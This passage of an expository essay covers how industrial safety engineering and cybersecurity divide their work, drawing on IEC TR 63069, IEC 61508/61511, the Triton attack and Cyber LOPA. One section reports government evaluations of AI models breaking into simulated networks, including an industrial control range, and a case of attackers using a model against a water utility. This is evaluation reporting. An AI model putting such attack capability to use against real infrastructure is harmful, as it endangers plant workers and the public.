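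Resolving other conflicts weakens either safety or security. EU Rail requires a component whose log is full to overwrite the oldest entries, because a device that ran out of storage might stop working. An attacker could generate harmless entries until they overwrite the record of the attack. The essential function rightly comes first, but the security specialists should copy the log to another machine.

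The rule on essential functions doesn't help when both options could impair safety. Suppose the supplier of the safety controller issues a patch for a flaw that lets a certain message change the trip limit, but has not finished testing the patch for SIL 3. The untested patch might stop the trip from working, and an attacker might do the same through the unpatched flaw. Nobody has a reliable figure for either risk. The company may be able to postpone the choice by disconnecting the workstation and the data link. It would lose the status display and the ability to change the program, but the trip would keep running. If it can't disconnect them, the plant manager has to choose, and the security specialists should add the remaining risk, either the open flaw or the untested patch, to the exclusions in the hand-over document.

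## Keeping the assumption true in operation

A shut-off valve usually wears out slowly enough for a yearly test to find the fault in time, but a security countermeasure can become useless in a day if somebody publishes a flaw in the safety controller or a technician leaves the key in its switch. Meanwhile, the safety analysis, with its figure of 0.0005, may stay unchanged for ten years.

Clause 8, the last in IEC TR 63069, covers incident response readiness and incident handling in no more than two pages. Clause 3.1.1 defines incident handling as detecting, reporting, assessing, responding to, dealing with and learning from security incidents. Incident response covers only the actions that resolve an incident and restore normal operation. Both definitions come from a general standard on information security, and neither mentions the safety analysis. The reactor's security team could clean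 the workstation, restore the trip program and close the incident without telling the safety engineers that their figure had been wrong for a month.

### What to watch

IEC 62443-2-1:2024 sets requirements for the security programme of the asset owner, the company that runs the plant. They cover policies and procedures for configuration management, user access, security events and incidents, and similar matters. Some control systems run for more than twenty years and can't meet every technical requirement, so the standard lets the owner use compensating measures for them.

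At the reactor, the programme would have to show whether the countermeasures in the hand-over document still work. Some of the checks might be these:

| What to watch | How a change would show |
|---|---|
| Position of the key switch | The controller reports it on the operators' screens |
| Trip limit and program | A separate computer compares them with the approved copy |
| Connections between zones | An engineer compares the firewall settings with the zone drawing |
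| Newly published flaws | The security engineer matches suppliers' notices to the asset register |
| Commands to the safety controller | A tap on the network copies them for analysis |

Vardhan and colleagues report that industrial controllers often keep minimal logs, so an attacker can issue critical commands without leaving a trail. The tap compensates for this by copying the traffic for analysis elsewhere, as better-run plants do. The program comparison also has to run on a computer other than the engineering workstation, since an attacker who controls the workstation could make it display the old trip limit.

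A month with no sign of intrusion is weak evidence that nobody has broken in. The intruders who cut off power in Ukraine in December 2015 had been inside the distribution companies' networks for months, according to Vardhan and colleagues.

### Events that reopen the safety analysis

Four kinds of event give the safety engineers a reason to look at their analysis again:

| Event | Question for the safety engineers |
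|---|---|
| New vulnerability | Could somebody use it to change, block or mislead the trip, given the other countermeasures? |
| Changed connection | Can one attacker now reach both the trip and the cooling? |
| Expired evidence | Which countermeasures has nobody checked since the last review? |
| Detected intrusion | Did the intruder reach anything the trip depends on, and is the program still the approved one? |

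Reopening the analysis rarely means redoing all of it. A flaw in the controller doesn't change the hazard, the valves or the figure of 0.0005, but that figure holds only if no attacker has disabled the trip, and the flaw puts that in doubt. A changed connection can also affect the estimate of how often the plant will need the trip. If the company gives the supplier of the cooling equipment remote access, an attacker may be able to switch the cooling off from outside, and one cooling failure in 10 years is no longer a safe estimate.

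If every published flaw reopened every analysis, the engineers would soon stop reading the notices. The number of notices may well grow, because AI systems are getting better at finding flaws. For this reason, New Zealand's NCSC, in *Frontier AI managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities* (2026), advises organisations to review whether their security is still fit for purpose. The hand-over document lists the equipment and connections on which the trip depends, so the security engineer can use it to decide which flaws to report to the safety engineers. The security engineer has to tell them about a flaw in the workstation, but can deal alone with one in the warehouse computers.

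### Running while protection is reduced

If a supplier announces a flaw that lets someone change the trip limit, and the next shutdown is two months away, the operator has to decide whether the reactor can keep running until then.

A short calculation shows what is at stake. If the trip does not work at all, the vessel bursts whenever the cooling fails, or 0.1 times a year. The company tolerates 0.0002 bursts a year, so the reactor uses up a whole year's tolerance in:

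0.0002 ÷ 0.1 per year = 0.002 years, or about 17.5 hours

With a relief valve that fails on 1 demand in 100, the vessel would burst an average of 0.001 times a year without the trip. The plant would then use up a year's tolerable risk in 73 days, which is long enough to reach the shutdown. Both periods assume that the cooling fails by accident. If an intruder may also control the cooling, the plant cannot safely wait for any length of time.

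A newly announced flaw therefore calls for a different response than a changed program. After an announcement, the trip probably still works, and the company can disconnect the workstation and the data link, check the program and set a date for the patch. If the program has changed and nobody can explain why, the operators should treat the trip as failed and shut down. They should also cut the power to the shut-off valves by hand, because a controller with an altered program may not carry out a stop command.

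IEC 61511, the counterpart of IEC 61508 for the process industries, already covers running a plant without a safety device, for example while technicians repair a transmitter. It permits this only if a hazard analysis has found that compensating measures are in place and reduce the risk enough. The same rule would suit a safety function whose security is in doubt. A company would need to have a measure in place, such as a relief valve or an operator who watches an independent pressure gauge, before asking for more time to resolve the doubt.

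Keeping the plant running should also require more approval than stopping it. A shift supervisor who finds an altered trip limit at night needs the authority to stop the reactor without calling anybody. Keeping it running should require the plant manager's signature, after the security engineer has described what no longer works and the safety engineer has said what depended on it. The signed approval should include the compensating measures and an end date. Otherwise a temporary exception can last until the next incident, because stopping costs money every day and the flaw may never cost anything.

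Srinivasan and Karimi cite Copper Mountain, a Canadian mining company that found ransomware on its office systems in 2022. It isolated its operations, switched to manual processes and shut down its mill to find out whether the attack had affected the control system. They note that companies now commonly disconnect a plant from an infected office network, and that production suffers because plants rely on office systems for shipping and inventory. A plant manager who has never tried running the reactor disconnected may have no choice but to shut it down during an attack.

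### The Triton attack

The safety controllers in the 2017 Triton attack, like the reactor's, were meant to shut down a process before it became dangerous. FireEye, a security company that investigated the incident, described it that December in *Attackers Deploy New ICS Attack Framework "TRITON"*. The US Department of Justice gave a further account in March 2022, when it unsealed an indictment against an employee of a Russian defence-ministry research institute. No court has tested the indictment's allegations.

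According to FireEye, the attackers gained remote access to the safety system's engineering workstation and used it to try to reprogram the controllers. Each controller had redundant processors that compared their programs. When the programs failed this comparison, some controllers went to their safe state and the process stopped. FireEye concluded with moderate confidence that the attackers had caused the shutdown by accident while developing the means to do physical damage, partly because they could have stopped the plant with a simple command but had repeatedly tried to install a working program of their own. The Justice Department alleges that the attackers wanted the safety system to let the plant run dangerously while everything appeared normal.

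Several assumptions had failed by then. The attackers had come in through the company's office network and could reach the safety workstation. The manufacturer, Schneider Electric, said that somebody had left the controllers' key switches in the position that permits program changes. According to Srinivasan and Karimi, the attack also challenged the broader belief that the safety system will prevent damage even if an attacker takes over the ordinary control system.

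The response to the first warning also failed. The indictment describes two automatic shutdowns. Julian Gutmanis, who helped respond to the attack, told a conference in 2019 that the first came in June and the second in August, and that nobody had recognised the first as an attack. The engineers could not properly explain the first shutdown, and the plant restarted with the intruders still in its network. An unexplained action by a safety system therefore belongs with the four events that reopen the analysis, even though it looks like a maintenance problem.

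The key switch is the most instructive detail of the Triton attack for the principle in IEC TR 63069. A security assessment could have correctly listed the switch as a countermeasure, but it was ineffective because somebody had left the key in the wrong position. A safety analysis that assumed effective security would have given the same failure probability with the key in either position. Triton is therefore good evidence that the assumption can be false for months at a plant where nobody suspects it.

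The case is poor evidence that the method is wrong. The plant could not have followed a report that IEC published two years later, and one failed environment does not show how many others held. An integrated analysis of attacks and accidents would have depended on the same key. It is somewhat reassuring that a comparison designers normally include to catch hardware faults caught the intruders' mistake. But more careful attackers might have got the altered program past that comparison, and no shutdown would then have prompted an investigation.

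### Attackers with AI systems

The Triton attackers needed people who could study a proprietary controller for a long time. Whether such skill will stay scarce matters for any security assessment. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gathers partial evidence on this by having models attack simulated networks called cyber ranges.

One of these ranges, "Cooling Tower", involves a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete it in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* notes that the model got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections, so its failure showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. By May, a newer version of the same model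 had completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* A company reassured by the April result would have needed to reconsider within weeks.

The cyber ranges used that spring were easy targets in some ways. The models started with access to a small network that had no active defenders, and they weren't penalised for setting off alarms. Completing seven steps under those conditions doesn't show that a model could defeat a safety controller whose key switch is in the right position while an engineer watches for changes.

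AISI also estimates the length of tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026, every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. At 4.7 months per doubling, the length grows almost sixfold in a year (2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9). AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction, and only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more.

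A harder test followed in December 2026, though on an office network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The network took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra took it over in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

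AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Nobody was monitoring the network or responding to the attack, one important Windows protection was off, and an error in the router's settings gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI still considers the results a minimum, because the models could do better with bigger budgets or human help. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

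Other evidence also points to limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Its success rate at evasion was 52%, compared with 51% for its predecessor. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that attackers used Claude against a Mexican water utility in January 2026 and identified its monitoring interfaces, but failed to breach the operational controls. That is a brief press account of one attack, and the model may have been weaker than those AISI tested later in the year.

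Safeguards on commercial models give some temporary protection. Users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, and its developer cannot withdraw it. AISI found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best downloadable models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Haigh expects downloadable models comparable to Astra during 2027.

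For the reactor, this matters most in the choice of security level. If a model can supply, for a few hundred dollars, the sophistication that separates level 3 from level 2, attackers assessed at level 2 may attack like those at level 3. The tests do not show that this has happened for safety controllers, but they make it unwise to rule out an attacker on the grounds that few people have the skill.

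### How long a claim can stand

The NCSC now advises organisations to treat risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. A reactor assessment that specialists finished in 2025 would therefore need review, even if nothing at the plant has changed. By the same reasoning, the one-year limit in the hand-over document is too long for some countermeasures.

Passwords, firewalls and scanning stations work partly because getting past them takes skill, so evidence that they work becomes less reliable as that skill becomes easier to obtain. Six months seems a sensible limit on the age of this evidence, since downloadable AI models have been matching the abilities of closed ones after roughly that long. This is a judgement, because nobody has measured how fast a reactor's defences weaken. Evidence for a key switch that physically blocks program changes stays reliable for longer, and a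 yearly review of the switch's design is probably enough, provided that somebody checks the key's position every day. If the switch only sends a signal that software may ignore, the six-month limit applies to it too.

Most penetration tests have to wait for a shutdown, so a six-monthly renewal cannot include them all. At renewals between shutdowns, the specialists would compare settings, try new attacks on a test bench and check whether the attackers they excluded still cannot reach the system. They should also check whether each open flaw still has a countermeasure.

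The NCSC's advice to fix vulnerabilities within hours is hard to follow for the safety controller, because engineers have to retest the trip after a patch. It is easier to follow for surrounding equipment, such as a firewall or a supplier's remote-access server, which the company can patch without changing the trip program. The company still has to check that the patch does not block or delay genuine messages. If it can patch this equipment within a day, it has a better case for leaving the controller unpatched until the shutdown.

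Renewal also cannot replace monitoring. If a countermeasure fails at a random moment between two six-monthly reviews, the failure goes unnoticed for three months on average. With the trip disabled and no relief valve, the reactor uses up its yearly tolerance in 17.5 hours, so only the alarm on the trip limit and the daily program comparison could catch the change in time. With a relief valve, it takes 73 days, still less than three months.

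## Choosing between layered separation and joint analysis

To rely on the security assumption, the reactor's owner needs a hand-over document, a review of every countermeasure, constant monitoring, and new evidence every six months for some of the defences. An alternative is to drop the assumption and analyse accidental failures and attacks together, as causes of the same burst vessel. Engineers on the IEC committees argued about this before IEC TR 63069 was published, and they continued the argument over the next edition of IEC 61508.

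### The two camps

Bertrand Ricque, a programme manager at the French aerospace and defence company Safran, described the dispute in a November 2018 message that Ladkin passed on to the system-safety mailing list. One camp held that an attack is one more possible cause of a dangerous failure and therefore belongs in the hazard and risk analysis, where it may change what a safety function has to do and, in the worst case, raise its SIL. The other camp considered this far too expensive and complex for industry. It wanted a security environment around the safety functions so that their requirements would stay the same or nearly so. Ricque quoted one supporter of this approach as writing that a proper study of functional safety must treat the system as "free from security attacks".

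At the reactor, joint analysis could show early that a supplier's remote connection to the cooling system makes demands on the trip more frequent, so the trip needs a higher SIL or a different design. A team that considers attacks only after the hazard analysis may not learn this until the company has ordered the equipment. According to Ricque, supporters of joint analysis thought it an insult to intelligence to treat a car, a plant or an aircraft as free from attack.

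Supporters of separation came mainly from machinery and manufacturing, and to some extent from the process industries. Ricque found their position understandable, because they can usually put safety into dedicated hardware and software. When they say "system", they mean this equipment, not the whole plant.

A metal press shows why layered separation can work. A light curtain, a row of beams in front of the press, stops the machine when a hand breaks a beam. If wires run straight from the curtain to a relay that cuts the motor's power, an attacker has no program to change or network to enter, and would have to stand at the press with tools. The manufacturer can calculate the failure probability once and sell the same press to hundreds of factories. If attacks counted towards the SIL, the press might need SIL 2 in one factory and SIL 3 in another.

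Both camps seem to have generalised from their own equipment. The reactor falls between the press and the aircraft because its trip has its own controller but a workstation can change that controller's software.

They also treated two separate decisions as one. A company can include attacks when it lists the ways the vessel might burst and still leave them out of the failure probability. The objection about cost is strong against including attacks in the probability, because that number would need constant revision, but much weaker against listing them.

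### One tree for faults and attacks

Hunter wrote that integrating safety and security risk management was desirable but impractical. Ladkin replied that engineers could treat unintentional and intentional malfunctions of electronic systems the same way, because qualitative fault trees and attack trees are essentially the same technique.

Both kinds of tree start from an unwanted event and work back to its causes. Causes that must occur together meet at an AND gate, and alternative causes meet at an OR gate. For the reactor, the vessel bursts if the cooling stops AND the trip fails. The cooling stops if it breaks down OR somebody switches it off. The trip fails if its equipment fails OR somebody raises the limit. Multiplying this out gives four routes to the same accident:

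| Cooling stops because | Trip fails because | Team likely to find it |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks down | Equipment fails | Safety |
| It breaks down | Somebody raises the limit | Either or neither |
| Somebody switches it off | Equipment fails | Either or neither |
| Somebody switches it off | Somebody raises the limit | Security |

The two middle rows are a good reason to draw one tree. A security specialist may see little harm in an attacker who can only switch off the cooling, since the trip should handle that. A safety engineer may never ask how often somebody could switch it off. Seeing the last row together also changes how the teams read it, because an AND gate normally reassures engineers that two things have to go wrong, but it offers little protection if one person can cause both.

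Ladkin's claim covers qualitative trees, which contain no probabilities. He traced the real conflict to the two professions' different notions of risk. Safety engineers multiply the probabilities of events that meet at an AND gate. This is valid for independent failures such as a worn pump and a sticking valve, but it would greatly underestimate the probability of the combined attack in the last row.

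### Putting attacks into the calculation

Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi (2020), in *Cyber LOPA*, tried to solve this problem with numbers. Their starting point is layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA), a method that process companies commonly use to decide whether a plant needs another safety function. Engineers list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each occurs, and multiply by the chance that every existing layer of protection fails:

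Accidents per year = sum over starting events of (events per year × chance that all layers fail)

If the total exceeds what the company tolerates, they add a safety function that is reliable enough to close the gap.

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Tantawy and colleagues point out that companies usually use separate sensors, computers and valves for the control and safety systems, but connect the two with a data link. An attacker can therefore attack the safety controller directly, or take over the control system first and reach the safety controller across the link. The second route may be easier because the safety controller trusts the control system.

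Their formula gives the highest PFD that the safety function may have from accidental failures alone:

PFD ≤ [T − R₁a − R₂b(1 − a)] ÷ [(R₃ − R₂b)(1 − a)]

The paper uses longer symbols, but the quantities are these:

- **T** is the accident frequency that the company tolerates.
- **a** is the chance that a direct attack takes over the safety controller.
- **b** is the chance that an attacker who already holds the control system gets from there into the safety controller.
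- **R₁** is the accident frequency if an attacker holds the safety controller.
- **R₃** is the accident frequency if the safety function fails for any other reason.
- **R₂** is the part of R₃ in which an attacker holds the control system.

The top line subtracts the frequency of accidents that attacks would cause from the tolerable frequency. The frequency of accidents caused by accidental failures must not exceed the remainder.

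The case study concerns a chemical reactor that could overflow and kill two or more people. A real industrial control system at Qatar University runs a simulation of the reactor. The planned safety function consists of a level sensor, a safety controller and a shut-off valve. The company in the example tolerates one overflow per million years (T = 1). In the same unit, R₁ is 148.7, R₂ is 7.58 and R₃ is 116.9.

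Under conventional LOPA, with no attacks on the two controllers, the safety function may fail on 1 demand in 113. Tantawy and colleagues choose 0.003 for a and 0.0426 for b. Direct attacks then account for 148.7 × 0.003 = 0.446 of the one tolerable overflow, and attacks through the control system for another 0.322, which leaves 0.232 for accidental failures. Dividing this by the denominator, about 116, gives a PFD of 0.002, or 1 failure in 500 demands, so the hardware requirement is more than four times as strict as it is without attacks.

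Engineers then design the safety function, security specialists assess that design, both put the new figures into the formula, and the cycle repeats. In the example, the first design fails once in 600 demands, but the security assessment gives 0.004 for a and 0.03 for b. With these values, the formula requires about one failure in 650 demands (the paper prints 643), so the engineers improve the hardware to one failure in 650. Tantawy and colleagues assumed these results to show how the cycle works and did not design the safety function in detail.

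### Where the probabilities come from

Tantawy and colleagues derive the attack probabilities from attack trees in which each step has a chance of success. They based these chances on their own penetration tests and a public database of software flaws. Many are round numbers, such as 0.1 for gaining full control of the controller and 0.5 for knowing the communication protocol. They acknowledge that researchers dispute such probabilities, that no agreed data exist, and that their own are illustrative.

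At least one of the paper's probabilities looks wrong. The paper gives 0.2813 for the chance that an attacker gets from the safety controller into the control system. Adding the probabilities of three alternative steps (0.5 + 0.125 + 0.5 = 1.125) and multiplying by those of the other two steps (0.5 × 0.5) gives this figure, but the sum cannot be a probability because it exceeds 1. If the three alternatives are independent, the figure should be about 0.195, and the hardware requirement eases from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 445.

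This slip does little damage, but small changes in a can do a lot. Keeping b at 0.0426 and varying only a gives these requirements:

| Chance that a direct attack succeeds (a) | Highest permitted failure rate | Band |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 172 | SIL 2 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 220 | SIL 2 |
| 0.002 | 1 in 306 | SIL 2 |
| 0.003 | 1 in 500 | SIL 2 |
| 0.004 | 1 in 1,390 | SIL 3 |
| 0.005 | No hardware is good enough | None |

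Tantawy and colleagues call the sensitivity acceptable for small probabilities if the error in them is around 0.001, and they advise designers to avoid the region where it rises steeply. Their example is close to that region. An error of 0.001 moves it up a band and an error of 0.002 makes the design impossible, but nobody can estimate the probability of an attack on a safety controller that precisely.

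The frequency of attacks matters just as much. The paper assumes that successful attacks on the control system start an overflow sequence once in 100 years. It suggests estimating insider attacks from the number of employees with access and their working hours, but says that nobody can accurately estimate attacks from the rest of the world. If successful attacks started the sequence once in 10 years and everything else stayed the same, the safety function would have to fail on fewer than 1 in 20,000 demands, which is SIL 4.

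This is strong evidence for separation's supporters that joint calculation is impractical, but the formula remains useful for comparing designs. Setting b to zero, which assumes the data link can carry nothing into the safety controller, relaxes the requirement from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 210. That is a reason to install a one-way link, and it doesn't depend much on whether a is 0.002 or 0.003. Conventional LOPA would give 1 in 113 with either kind of link, so engineers using it would see no benefit in the safer one.

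### Separate analyses with agreed meeting points

Johnson, Gheraibia and Kelly (2020), in *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)*, reject a single figure for safety and security risk. They consider the two incommensurable, meaning that no common standard can measure both, and suspect this is one reason no combined method has caught on. They point out, for example, that safety engineers avoid risk, while security specialists often weigh it against a benefit, and that a second controller makes a plant more reliable but gives an attacker one more device to try.

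They also distinguish two ways in which an attacker can undermine a safety analysis. The real risk may be higher than the estimate, or the estimate may be too uncertain to support a conclusion. They say most combined methods deal only with the first. Cyber LOPA, for example, corrects the requirement from 113 to 500 but does not show how uncertain the 500 is.

Under their framework, the two professions keep their own methods and meet at synchronisation points, planned occasions when each gives the other the information it needs. The procedure for creating these has five steps:

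1. The teams agree on a common vocabulary and on categories for their requirements.
2. The safety engineers do their own analysis.
3. The security specialists do theirs.
4. The teams link each safety item to the security items that could affect it.
5. When something changes on one side, they follow the links to see what it affects on the other.

For the case study, Johnson and colleagues took 27 software design requirements from IEC 61508 and 21 requirements from Common Criteria, a standard for evaluating product security. They sorted these into seven types and linked safety and security requirements of the same type. The type covering resources and timing, for example, includes a safety requirement for a guaranteed maximum response time and security requirements for time stamps and rules about which messages go first.

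They then built the links into a Bayesian network, a model in which changing one probability updates all those that depend on it. When a user marks a class of security requirements as violated, the model calculates the probability that the system has entered each of three undesirable states: a violation of timing, failure behaviour or communication. In a fourth state, no safety requirement is violated.

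If the reactor's security team found that the filter no longer gave pressure readings priority over other traffic, the probability of the timing state in the model would rise. A safety engineer who had never read Common Criteria would then know to check whether the trip still acts within two seconds. Ladkin's turbine engineers neither sent nor received such a message about their unencrypted cable.

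The second part of the framework covers the people and organisations involved, including whether the staff are competent, whether somebody has the authority to settle disputes, and whether the teams have a deadline for exchanging information. Johnson and colleagues expect companies to need a new role to manage this, because they would otherwise overlook tasks that belong to neither profession.

The case study provides limited evidence. It covers one exchange of information at one stage of development, and Johnson and colleagues say that a fuller evaluation would need an industrial project. They made the links by expert judgement, using a method from social science to record their reasons so that others could dispute them. The network does not represent time, so it cannot show how long a fault lasted. The model also gives no warning that one requirement affects another unless someone has linked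 them, so Ladkin's completeness criticism applies here too.

Even so, this framework seems the most practical way to put Hunter's assurance reading of IEC TR 63069 into practice, because it specifies what the two groups should exchange and when, without requiring anyone to guess how likely an attack is. Johnson and colleagues note that standards for aircraft and medical devices already include some synchronisation points, but regard these as the minimum.

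### What the published standards require

*Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* collects the relevant clauses of both standards. Since 2010, IEC 61508 has required engineers to identify hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, expressly including "malevolent or unauthorised action". If such action is a foreseeable security threat, they "should" analyse the threats, and if they find any, they "should" analyse the vulnerabilities. The standard only recommends these two analyses, and they appear to be the recommendations that Ladkin wanted to turn into requirements.

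This clause is a problem for the strict reading of IEC TR 63069. A safety team that ignored attacks altogether, even when listing hazards, would break a binding rule in the standard that the technical report is meant to help it apply.

IEC 61511, the version for the process industries, goes further. Since its 2016 edition, companies "shall" carry out a security risk assessment of the safety system. The consultancy Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* calls this the most notable change from the perspective of process safety. The assessment has to describe:

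- the devices it covers
- the threats that could exploit vulnerabilities
- the possible consequences and their likelihood
- any need for additional risk reduction
- the measures taken against the threats

Another clause requires the design to provide the necessary resilience against these risks. The 2016 text, with a 2017 amendment, was still the current version in the set that IEC (2026) began selling in February.

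IEC 61511 requires a security assessment but lets the company carry it out separately or as part of a wider assessment of the plant's automation. In Johnson and colleagues' terms, it sets a synchronisation point without changing the methods. The chapter that quotes these clauses expresses doubt that they are enough, noting, for example, that IEC 61511 requires access control but gives no guidance on who should have access.

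The machinery standards stay closer to separation. IEC 62061, which covers the safety-related control systems of machines, excludes security measures from its scope, and IEC refers readers to IEC TR 63074, the predecessor of the machinery security specification IEC TS 63074. The contents list of IEC TS 63074 has separate headings for safety objectives and security objectives, followed by a security risk assessment and a strategy for responding to the risks. This matches Ricque's account of where the supporters of separation came from.

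IEC PAS 63325, the now withdrawn specification on the life cycle of control systems, came closest to joint analysis. Its chapter on risk assessment covered hazard analysis and threat assessment in one clause, followed by clauses on risk criteria and on resolving conflicts.

### The third edition of IEC 61508

The third edition of IEC 61508 mattered most in the dispute because so many other standards build on it. When the first committee draft appeared in October 2022, Ladkin (2022), in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, wrote that cybersecurity was "essentially completely left out". He had reduced his role in the revision in December 2019 because of how the committee was handling cybersecurity. He blamed company politics over responsibility and liability, and engineers whose knowledge of computer security was superficial. He also recalled a senior safety engineer at a very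 large company telling colleagues that nobody could effectively do anything about Triton, a claim he considered plainly false.

The draft that followed in February 2025, which IEC sent to its national committees for a vote, is a compromise. Part 1 requires engineers to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions during the hazard and risk analysis, for all relevant stages of the safety life cycle. Outside that analysis, like the draft of part 2, it sets no binding requirements for malicious action and refers to IEC 62443 and IEC TR 63069. It does not cover precautions against unauthorised people or the development of security policies.

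The draft's scope adds that if a security assessment finds a reasonably foreseeable risk, "it is essential that measures be taken" in all relevant phases to protect functional safety. This partly meets Ladkin's demand that somebody act on the results. But a binding rule in an IEC standard normally uses "shall", so a company might argue that "essential" is only advice.

IEC had not published the edition by mid-November 2026. Part 2 reached formal approval stage on 29 May, according to IEC. Voting on part 1 closed on 13 November, when the catalogue entry still listed it as in development (IEC, 2026). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The catalogue's summary of part 1 keeps the binding rules on malicious action within the hazard analysis and still refers to IEC TR 63069. It omits the sentence about essential measures, perhaps because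 it is a summary.

The joint camp kept attacks on the list of possible causes of a hazard, where they had been since 2010, while the separation camp kept them out of the rules for designing and calculating a safety function. This division is sensible given what Cyber LOPA shows about the numbers, but it makes companies depend heavily on IEC TR 63069 to connect the list to the design. Ladkin, who called the report awful, noted in 2022 that the proposal to turn it into a technical specification changed little of its content.

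### The EU Machinery Regulation

For companies that sell machines in Europe, the law may matter more than any of these standards. The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027 under its corrected text. Under its essential requirement on "Protection against corruption", connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. Manufacturers must adequately protect safety-critical software and data against accidental and intentional corruption, and the machine must collect evidence of interventions in that software.

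Where the circumstances and risks call for it, control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazard. The regulation treats accidents and attacks as causes of the same hazard, as advocates of joint analysis wanted, but doesn't prescribe a combined calculation. This adds little work for the maker of the hard-wired press, but a manufacturer whose press takes its safety settings from a tablet can no longer leave security entirely to the factory that buys it.

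### Criteria for the choice

Layered separation was plausible in machinery because the safety hardware was separate. If the safety function has its own sensors, logic and valves, an attacker who takes over the ordinary control system cannot stop it from acting. Engineers can test this by giving the control system false settings on a test bench and checking that the trip still works. If one controller handles both control and safety, there is no separate safety system to put a security environment around.

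The company also has to be able to verify the boundary, because documented boundaries are often wrong. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* draws on a survey of nuclear power plants by the British institute Chatham House, which found operators charging phones and tablets from USB ports in the control room, undocumented internet connections, and networks wrongly believed to be isolated. In 1992, malware entered one plant through a maintenance contractor's remote connection, and it got in partly because that connection had been carefully built. The company can therefore trust a boundary more if an engineer can inspect it in a morning than if it exists only on a drawing of several hundred devices.

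A boundary does little to stop people who work inside it. The usual safeguard is to have them work in pairs, but the same chapter explains why this works better for guards than for programmers. Two guards on patrol can watch each other, but someone standing next to a programmer can't necessarily see what the programmer is doing. At the reactor, the second person should therefore compare the new program with the approved one afterwards, not just watch the change. If one employee can alter both the cooling and the trip, and nobody makes this comparison, the teams need to jointly analyse what that employee could do.

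An attacker can use shared components to get from one system to the other. The data link in the Qatar example more than doubled the hardware requirement compared with a link that lets no data in. Power supplies, maintenance laptops and a common password system can have the same effect, though engineers often leave them off the diagram of the safety function. The teams can examine one or two shared items in turn, but with dozens the separate analyses are no longer independent, and a joint analysis may even be cheaper.

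The choice depends partly on what changes quickly. Johnson and colleagues point out that a safety argument normally holds until someone makes a major change to the system or its use, while a security argument may need revising at any time because of new vulnerabilities. If only the threats change quickly, separation has an advantage, because the specialists can replace a firewall without revising the PFD calculation. If the plant's own connections change quickly, the boundary moves with them, and the safety engineers are soon relying on an environment that no longer exists.

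These criteria give different answers for different equipment:

| Criterion | Hard-wired press | Reactor with its own safety controller | Reactor with one shared controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate hardware | Yes | Yes | No |
| Verifiable boundary | Yes | Mostly, apart from laptops and USB drives | Doubtful |
| Trusted insiders | Tampering needs tools and access to the press | Only with an independent check of program changes | Hard to ensure, since many people need access |
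| Few shared components | Yes | One data link and some maintenance equipment | No |
| Slow change | Yes | Yes for the trip, less so for remote access | No |

The press manufacturer can reasonably leave attacks to the factory's security specialists. The owner of the shared controller should analyse faults and attacks together from the start, then check whether the cheaper design is still cheaper.

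The reactor with its own controller needs both approaches. The safety engineers can calculate the trip's accidental PFD on their own, because nobody knows what number to add for attacks. Both teams should draw the tree of causes together before they fix the SIL, focusing mostly on the rows in which a person switches off the cooling. This takes a few meetings and requires no new certificate for the controller, so the objection about cost is weak here.

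## Dividing AI safety and AI security work by the same rule

Companies that develop large AI models also employ two groups of specialists. One tries to stop a model from helping people do harm, for example by training it to refuse questions about making nerve gas. The other protects the model's weights, the numbers produced by training and needed to run a copy. Someone who steals the weights can train the model to stop refusing. The first group therefore depends on the second, much as the reactor trip depends on whoever guards the workstation.

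Nobody appears to have published a comparison between this work and IEC TR 63069. The comparison below is an original analogy that neither IEC nor any AI developer has endorsed. The nearest standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers a different case, in which AI is part of a safety function, such as a camera that stops a press when it recognises a hand. Even there, the risk factors include both hardware problems and adversarial vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that somebody can exploit with specially made inputs.

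### How researchers draw the line

In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024), Qi, Huang and colleagues made an early attempt to distinguish AI safety from AI security. They separated the goal of limiting the harm an AI system causes from the goal of protecting the system from attackers, and argued that security is often a precondition for safety. Hunter made the same point about industrial plants.

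*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) assigns unintentional failures to safety and deliberate attacks to security, as the industrial standards do. Misuse is hard to classify this way. A user who asks for a nerve gas recipe is acting deliberately but has not broken into anything, and a model that answers is responding as it does to any other chemistry question.

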